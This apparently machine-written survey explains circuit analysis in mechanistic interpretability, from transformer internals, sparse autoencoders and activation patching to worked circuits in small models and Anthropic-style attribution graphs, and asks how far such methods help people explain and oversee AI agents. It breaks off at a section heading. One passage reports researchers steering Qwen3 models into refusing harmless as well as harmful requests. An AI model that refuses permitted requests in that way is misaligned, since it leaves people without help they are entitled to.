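# Circuit analysis of neural networks and the explanation of AI agents' decisions

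## Networks, circuits, agents, and what it means to explain a decision

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining a neural network's behaviour by looking for the internal parts that produce it and working out the steps those parts carry out. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks. The field exists because nobody writes down the method a network uses to answer a question. Developers design a training process, and that process sets the network's numerical weights, often billions of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight and can calculate every output exactly, yet typically do not know how the network performs a given task.

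The most detailed circuit analyses so far cover narrow behaviours in small and medium-sized language models. But many of the systems people now use are agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Can knowledge of circuits explain why an agent acted as it did, and is partial knowledge enough for people to oversee one? The answers depend on what the parts of a network are and what counts as an explanation.

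### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the rule for layer ℓ as

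h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h is the residual stream and F is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. A last step converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much any one part pushed towards a particular next word.

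Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, mixes the contents of their residual streams using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head working at "in" can bring forward information from "Tower". An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of units called neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Elhage and colleagues confined their 2021 study mostly to models of one or two layers with no MLP layers, because they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

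The numbers a network computes at a given layer and token while processing an input are its activations.

### Features and superposition

People can't read meaning directly from activations, so researchers try to describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The definition of a feature remains unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues considered three without firmly committing to any. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers use "feature" both for a thing inside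 the model (a neuron, a direction) and for what it represents (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). Researchers can find a direction without knowing what it represents, so they have to establish that separately.

In language models, few features seem to have a neuron to themselves, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had only two dimensions to store five features. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged like the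 corners of a pentagon.

Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero. If features are rarely active together, the network can filter out most of this noise, and the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the remaining interference. Large models can fit far more features because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

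If superposition is the problem, a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo it. This is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation x, it computes feature strengths f(x) and a reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W₂ is one dictionary direction. Training minimises

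‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which encourages using few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to small models. One feature they found was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of a following "s", as in "let's". Other features in the same dictionary were active on the apostrophes in "don't" and "we'll".

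In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active features at a time. When they put the reconstructions back into the running model, most of its performance survived in the first two layers. Recovery then dropped markedly before improving again in deeper layers. So a dictionary can lose something that the model uses. It also depends on its makers' choices, since a larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several finer ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single decomposition is the true one, and would judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Dictionary features later became the building blocks of attribution graphs, diagrams that show which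 features influenced which others on a single prompt.

### Testing what the parts do

To learn whether part of a network matters, researchers change it and watch the output. The crudest way is ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that ablation disturbs all the information an activation carries at once. For example, an activation at some point in "The Colosseum is in" may carry the fact that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

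Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the detail being studied, and replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs and recommend measuring the difference between the logits of two competing answers. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

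| Run | Prompt | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | 9.5 | 11.5 | −2.0 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in, with one activation copied from the clean run | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

The corruption lowered the difference by 6.0, from 4.0 to −2.0. The patch restored 4.5 of that, a share of 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75. A share of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean behaviour.

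A patching result of 0.75 does not mean that a part does three quarters of the computation, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the behaviour in full, because that activation already contains the result of everything upstream. Copying only the head's clean output restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour. The opposite experiment, patching corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it, and here it shows that the head is necessary.

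Either way, the result covers only the difference between the chosen prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country someone leads will reveal the parts of the network that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

Two further tools work on directions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, for instance whether a statement is true. Its success shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more before they call an activation a representation: removing the information must harm the model's performance, and inserting it where it does not belong must mislead the model in a predictable way. (A natural language autoencoder, a newer device, turns an activation into ordinary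 text instead of a yes or no.)

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He et al. looked for dictionary features that were active while Qwen3 models processed a refusal to help with hacking, then used selected features to steer the models towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

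### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections among them, that carries out a particular behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and ask how closely the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour. That is its faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives it as a ratio, where m is some measure of the behaviour averaged over a set of inputs:

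faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of full model − m with everything ablated).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with every part ablated, and 3.3 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit includes every part that matters, performance should fall to the fully ablated level.

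Published faithfulness scores vary a good deal. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores for circuits that handle garden-path sentences, whose opening words invite a wrong reading. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20, and the circuit for another scored 3.48. The second circuit matches the full model poorly, overshooting it more than threefold because it leaves out parts that, on balance, push the other way.

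Even a score of exactly 1 measures only outputs. Two different procedures, such as long multiplication and a lookup table, can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish this behavioural faithfulness from what they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate states to match the model's at each layer.

### Where the network sits in an agent

All of these methods take a network and an input, but an agent contains more than that. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that wraps around the model and controls how it runs.

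*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, details of the working environment and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

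The neural network runs only when the harness queries it. Each query in Codex is self-contained, so the prompt has to include anything from earlier steps that the model should take into account. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The agent's action at step 300 may therefore depend on what the shorter version kept.

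This makes "the decision" hard to locate. The patching example above dealt with a single token, but a command is a string of tokens, and the network computes each one in a separate pass through all its layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, while systems are what act in the world, and that explanations of models lose power where the relation between model and system is complex.

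### Four things people mean by an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of an agent's decision may want to predict the decision from the model's internals, find a way to change it, learn the steps that produced it, or learn under what conditions the agent would have decided differently.

Researchers weigh these goals differently. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) take understanding a network's decision-making to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, requiring a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon,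 and hold that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for.

A hypothetical case shows that researchers can predict and control a decision without knowing the steps that produced it. A customer-service agent either refunds a purchase or passes the case to a manager. Researchers train a probe on activations from a middle layer, and it predicts the choice correctly 95% of the time. When they add the probe's direction to the activations, the agent passes on nearly every case, and when they subtract it, the agent refunds nearly every purchase. Two different processes could explain these results. The model might compare the sum with the limit in the company's policy, or it might respond to angry language, which happens to accompany large sums in these cases. Both processes would produce the same representation at the middle layer. The probe and the steering act only on that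 representation, so they can't show which process produced it. An experimenter who patches the "Prize" neuron but never finds the attention head has the same problem.

The gap matters when a polite customer asks for a large refund. If anger caused the agent's earlier decision, the agent will pay this customer, against company policy. A probe trained at that layer may predict the payment correctly, but nobody could say why the agent made it. An investigator could find the condition without looking inside the network by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the trajectory with edited text. Here the edit would remove the anger and leave the sum unchanged. Researchers call this a black-box method because it uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods inspect the internals. But the investigator has to think of testing for anger, which a trace of the network's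 steps would have suggested.

A correct trace also doesn't establish what would have changed the decision, because a step can be part of how a decision came about even though the decision might have been the same without it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that normally do not perform a task but take over when researchers disable the ones that do. In one study, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

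## Circuits worked out in small language models

Researchers have come closest to a complete, checked explanation of a computation in networks small enough to test on every possible input. The standard example is a transformer that only does addition.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero at 113, so 60 + 70 is 17. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. The network soon got all the training problems right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen problems climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

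The network adds by rotating. Take a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The embedding turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

which amounts to turning the first point by the angle of the second. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

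cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency does a poor job of separating the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

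Nanda and colleagues inferred this algorithm from the network's weights and then tested it. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits could be approximated using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55%. Along those directions, the predicted functions of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The researchers then used ablation to get causal evidence. When they removed everything but the five frequencies from the logits, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been noise. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

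They also tracked the circuit during training. It formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on unseen problems jumped, so someone checking only the model's answers would have missed it.

Later work has confirmed the algorithm but found that not every network uses it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers given as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings produce different mechanisms. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can add without using these identities. A correct trace of one network may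 therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network multiplying modulo a prime is also doing addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had found all frequencies in use at once, which suggested a more complicated method than addition, but the paper attributes that result to how they analysed the network. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

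### Two heads that continue a pattern

Some small mechanisms recur in many language models, though no formula of this kind covers a whole model. The best known is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their 2021 study of tiny transformers. It continues repeated text. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "cat sat" and later "cat" again. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most weight to "sat", the position whose record matches, and copies that token to the output. The induction head needs the earlier head's result, so two-layer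 models had induction heads and one-layer models did not.

Induction heads follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that when token A appears again, they predict the token B that followed it before, whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined them by a test on random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. The researchers show the model a random sequence twice. An induction head must attend to (give weight to) the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and raise that token's logit.

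Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In the models they studied during training, this ability improved sharply at the same early point that induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the ability improved. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

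Later work provides some causal evidence for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference. This shows that these larger models depend on induction heads for an artificial task, but not that the heads account for "most in-context learning" in ordinary text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) begins to explain why the heads form. In a simplified transformer, changes along three directions in the space of weights accounted for an induction head's emergence, and the time it took to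 emerge grew with the square of the input's length.

### Indirect object identification

The most influential circuit in a real language model belongs to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how it finishes sentences like

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

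with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, varying the names, places and objects and putting the two names in either order. Their measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject, "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They first looked for the heads that acted directly on the logits, then for the heads that acted on those, and so on towards the input. To do this they used a refinement of activation patching that they called path patching. It changes only what a head passes along a chosen route and holds the other heads fixed, whereas ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the head. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with the names replaced by three unrelated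 ones, so that no name occurred twice.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In effect, it detects which name occurs twice, excludes that name and outputs the other.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
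| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", fetch this signal and turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Move the name when the regular name mover heads are disabled |

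For several classes the researchers tested the job directly. If a name mover head copies whatever it attends to, then its weights should turn any name into a high score for that name. They did so for over 95% of names, against under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads turned out to pass on two things, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. By altering these separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was roughly

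2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity,

where each term is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if the researchers have reversed it (an unrelated name counts as 0 for identity). With both reversed, the model preferred "John" to "Mary" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before. So the circuit depends more on where the repeated name stands than on what it is.

The induction heads behave as usual on random repeated text, but in this circuit they unexpectedly mark a repetition instead of predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this. A head's known function in one setting is evidence, but not proof, of its function in another.

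Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they disabled all three name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They selected the eight with the largest effect. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name mover heads, and the other four varied. The researchers guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity, but they did not test this.

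When researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. This percentage is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, and such figures vary with the ablation method. A cruder circuit with no backup or negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's score, so closeness to the full model could not show which circuit was the better account.

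The circuit did less well when tested for completeness. If it contains everything relevant, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. This held when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or one class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found some with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. Parts of the model outside the 26 heads were still doing the task, and the sets had no obvious meaning that would help identify those parts. The study also did not analyze the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when all of them except the first were removed.

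Even so, the researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail when both names were repeated, because its method rules out repeated names. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such errors. The researchers conceded that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit.

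### Greater-than

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the same model on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any number above 32. On average, the total probability the model gave to such numbers was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total it gave to the others.

In the "greater than" circuit, seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence. The MLP layers at that position, mainly the last three of the model's twelve, raise the scores of larger numbers. Each neuron favours some years and disfavours others, and no single neuron does the comparison, but the sum of the ten most important neurons in one layer already gives a rough "greater than". Two of the seven heads are also induction heads in the circuit for indirect objects.

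To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the rest of the model a prompt with the start year 1701, which contains no useful information. The score was 72.7%, or 89% of the original. When they instead gave 1701 only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%.

On other prompts, the circuit also handled price ranges and most of a rising series of years. But it was also active for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, and GPT-2 small gave larger numbers when the answer should be smaller. The circuit explains this mistake better than describing the behaviour as "knowing that wars end after they start" would. How the MLP layers make the comparison remains open. The years lie in order along a curve in the activations, but ablating the dimensions that hold this curve barely changed the result, even though the curve looks like the obvious basis for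 the comparison.

### Finding circuits automatically

Each of these studies took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which heads and MLP layers are nodes, and the connections between them are edges. Starting at the output, it goes through the edges into each node and does the following:

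1. It replaces what passes along the edge with the corresponding activation from a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model.
3. If the change is below a threshold τ, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

A higher threshold τ leaves a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit Hanna and colleagues had found by hand.

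ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On indirect object identification, it missed the negative name mover heads unless τ was very small, since an algorithm that keeps whatever helps performance tends to discard parts that hurt it. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, so they could check the circuits it found. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs.

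Cost is another obstacle. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects with calculus. If L is the measure of behaviour and e is the activation passing along an edge, then the effect of corrupting that edge is approximately

ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

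where the gradient ∂L/∂e says how fast L changes as e begins to move from its clean value. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training, supplies the gradients for all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, needed two forward passes and one backward pass in total, and matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two tasks out of three.

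The estimates were a poor guide to how much each edge matters, though they evidently ranked edges well enough to pick out a circuit. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

A straight-line estimate goes most badly wrong where the gradient is zero. Suppose that L equals e up to a value of 2 and stays at 2 beyond that, and that corruption takes e from 3 to 0. The true change in L is −2. But at e = 3 the curve is flat, so the formula gives 0 and the edge looks irrelevant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over m inputs between the corrupted one, x′, and the clean one, x:

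ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

They used m = 5. If e rises in proportion to the input, the five values in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two. The average gradient is therefore 0.6, and the estimate becomes −3 × 0.6 = −1.8.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this integrated-gradients version found circuits at least as faithful as those from the simpler formula, though true patching sometimes did better than both. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also found that two circuits can share most of their parts and still differ in faithfulness, so an automatic circuit's resemblance to a hand-made one is weak evidence that it works. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching misses important parts. They proposed corrections and a method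 for bounding the chance that some parts remain undetected.

These algorithms show which parts of the model remain in the circuit and how they connect. A person still has to work out what each part does, for example that one head moves names and another detects repetition.

### An attempt at 70 billion weights

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same methods to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter in multiple-choice questions, and deliberately left out how it works out which answer is true. Smaller models lack this skill. A version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, about chance, when it had to name the letter, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-weight model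 scored 68% on letters.

In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model's answer mostly followed the first question, so the methods had scaled up to this point. The researchers could also sort the heads by what they attended to. Some always favoured one letter, and some spread their attention evenly over all four. Others, the "correct letter" heads, attended to the label of the right answer and raised its logit, apparently using information that earlier heads had gathered from the answer's text.

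The correct letter heads seem to use both position in the list and the familiar letters A to D to some extent. Three dimensions of the vectors they use to compute attention did as well as the full set, and Lieberum and colleagues tested whether these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list" by relabelling the answers. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The researchers' attempt to write the heads' behaviour as a few lines of code was right only as a first approximation.

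The researchers also could not establish why the two parts with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect. They treated each MLP layer as a single block and did not find most of the circuit upstream of the 45 parts. They described their results as noisy and at times contradictory. The study traces how the model reports a choice but leaves out how it makes one, which is the most important omission for oversight.

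### What the cases have in common

In every case the model's output is a single sum, name, year or letter. For modular addition, the researchers could test all 12,769 inputs. English sentences are too numerous to test exhaustively, so the studies of language models rely on matched pairs of prompts and a measure the researchers choose by hand.

Those choices determine in advance what the circuit can explain. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, and comparing two names doesn't show what happens to the other 51% or why the model predicts a name at all. Lieberum and colleagues compared the four answer letters in Chinchilla only with one another, which hid the parts that make the model answer with a letter. They had found several of these parts and set them aside. Hanna, Liu and Variengien left out years that GPT-2 encodes as one token, including most of the twentieth century,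 because their measure needed the last two digits to be a separate token. An agent's command may run to dozens of tokens and depend on a long history, and there is seldom a second history that differs in just one respect to compare it with.

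## Tracing the computation behind single answers in larger models

Lieberum and colleagues treated each of Chinchilla's MLP layers as a single block, so they could measure how much a layer mattered but not what it contributed. Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, breaks MLP layers into features and builds an attribution graph from them. Each graph covers a single prompt, so researchers don't need a second, matched prompt.

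### A stand-in for the MLP layers

The method depends on a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. Instead of rebuilding the activation it receives, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and uses a few features to predict what comes out, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At each token position it computes

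a(ℓ) = σ(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP layer. The function σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs because their features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the signal layer by layer.

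Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they replaced the small model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. The transcoder for Haiku reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

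### From a prompt to a graph

A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each token. They also record the divisors the model uses to rescale the residual stream (its normalisation). They hold both fixed from then on.
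2. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected stand-in now matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt.
3. They compute how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They prune the resulting graph.
5. They group related features by hand.
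6. They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the third step simple, because the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's own threshold. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. For two features,

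w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · e_t,

summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from one place to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.4 from an error term. Its total input is 2.8, so it is active if its threshold is 1.0. Without the "Texas" feature, its input would be 0.8 and it would be inactive.

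Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of the edges along it, so two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 make a path of strength 0.2. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, N + N² + N³ + … adds up the strengths of paths of every length, giving each node's total influence on the output. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

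The grouping in the fifth step depends on judgement. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG)", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this completion, so the researchers merged the three. They tried several automatic grouping methods and found none sufficient.

The sixth step is essential because the error terms guarantee that the corrected stand-in gives the same output as the original model, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two work the same way.

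### Two steps to a state capital

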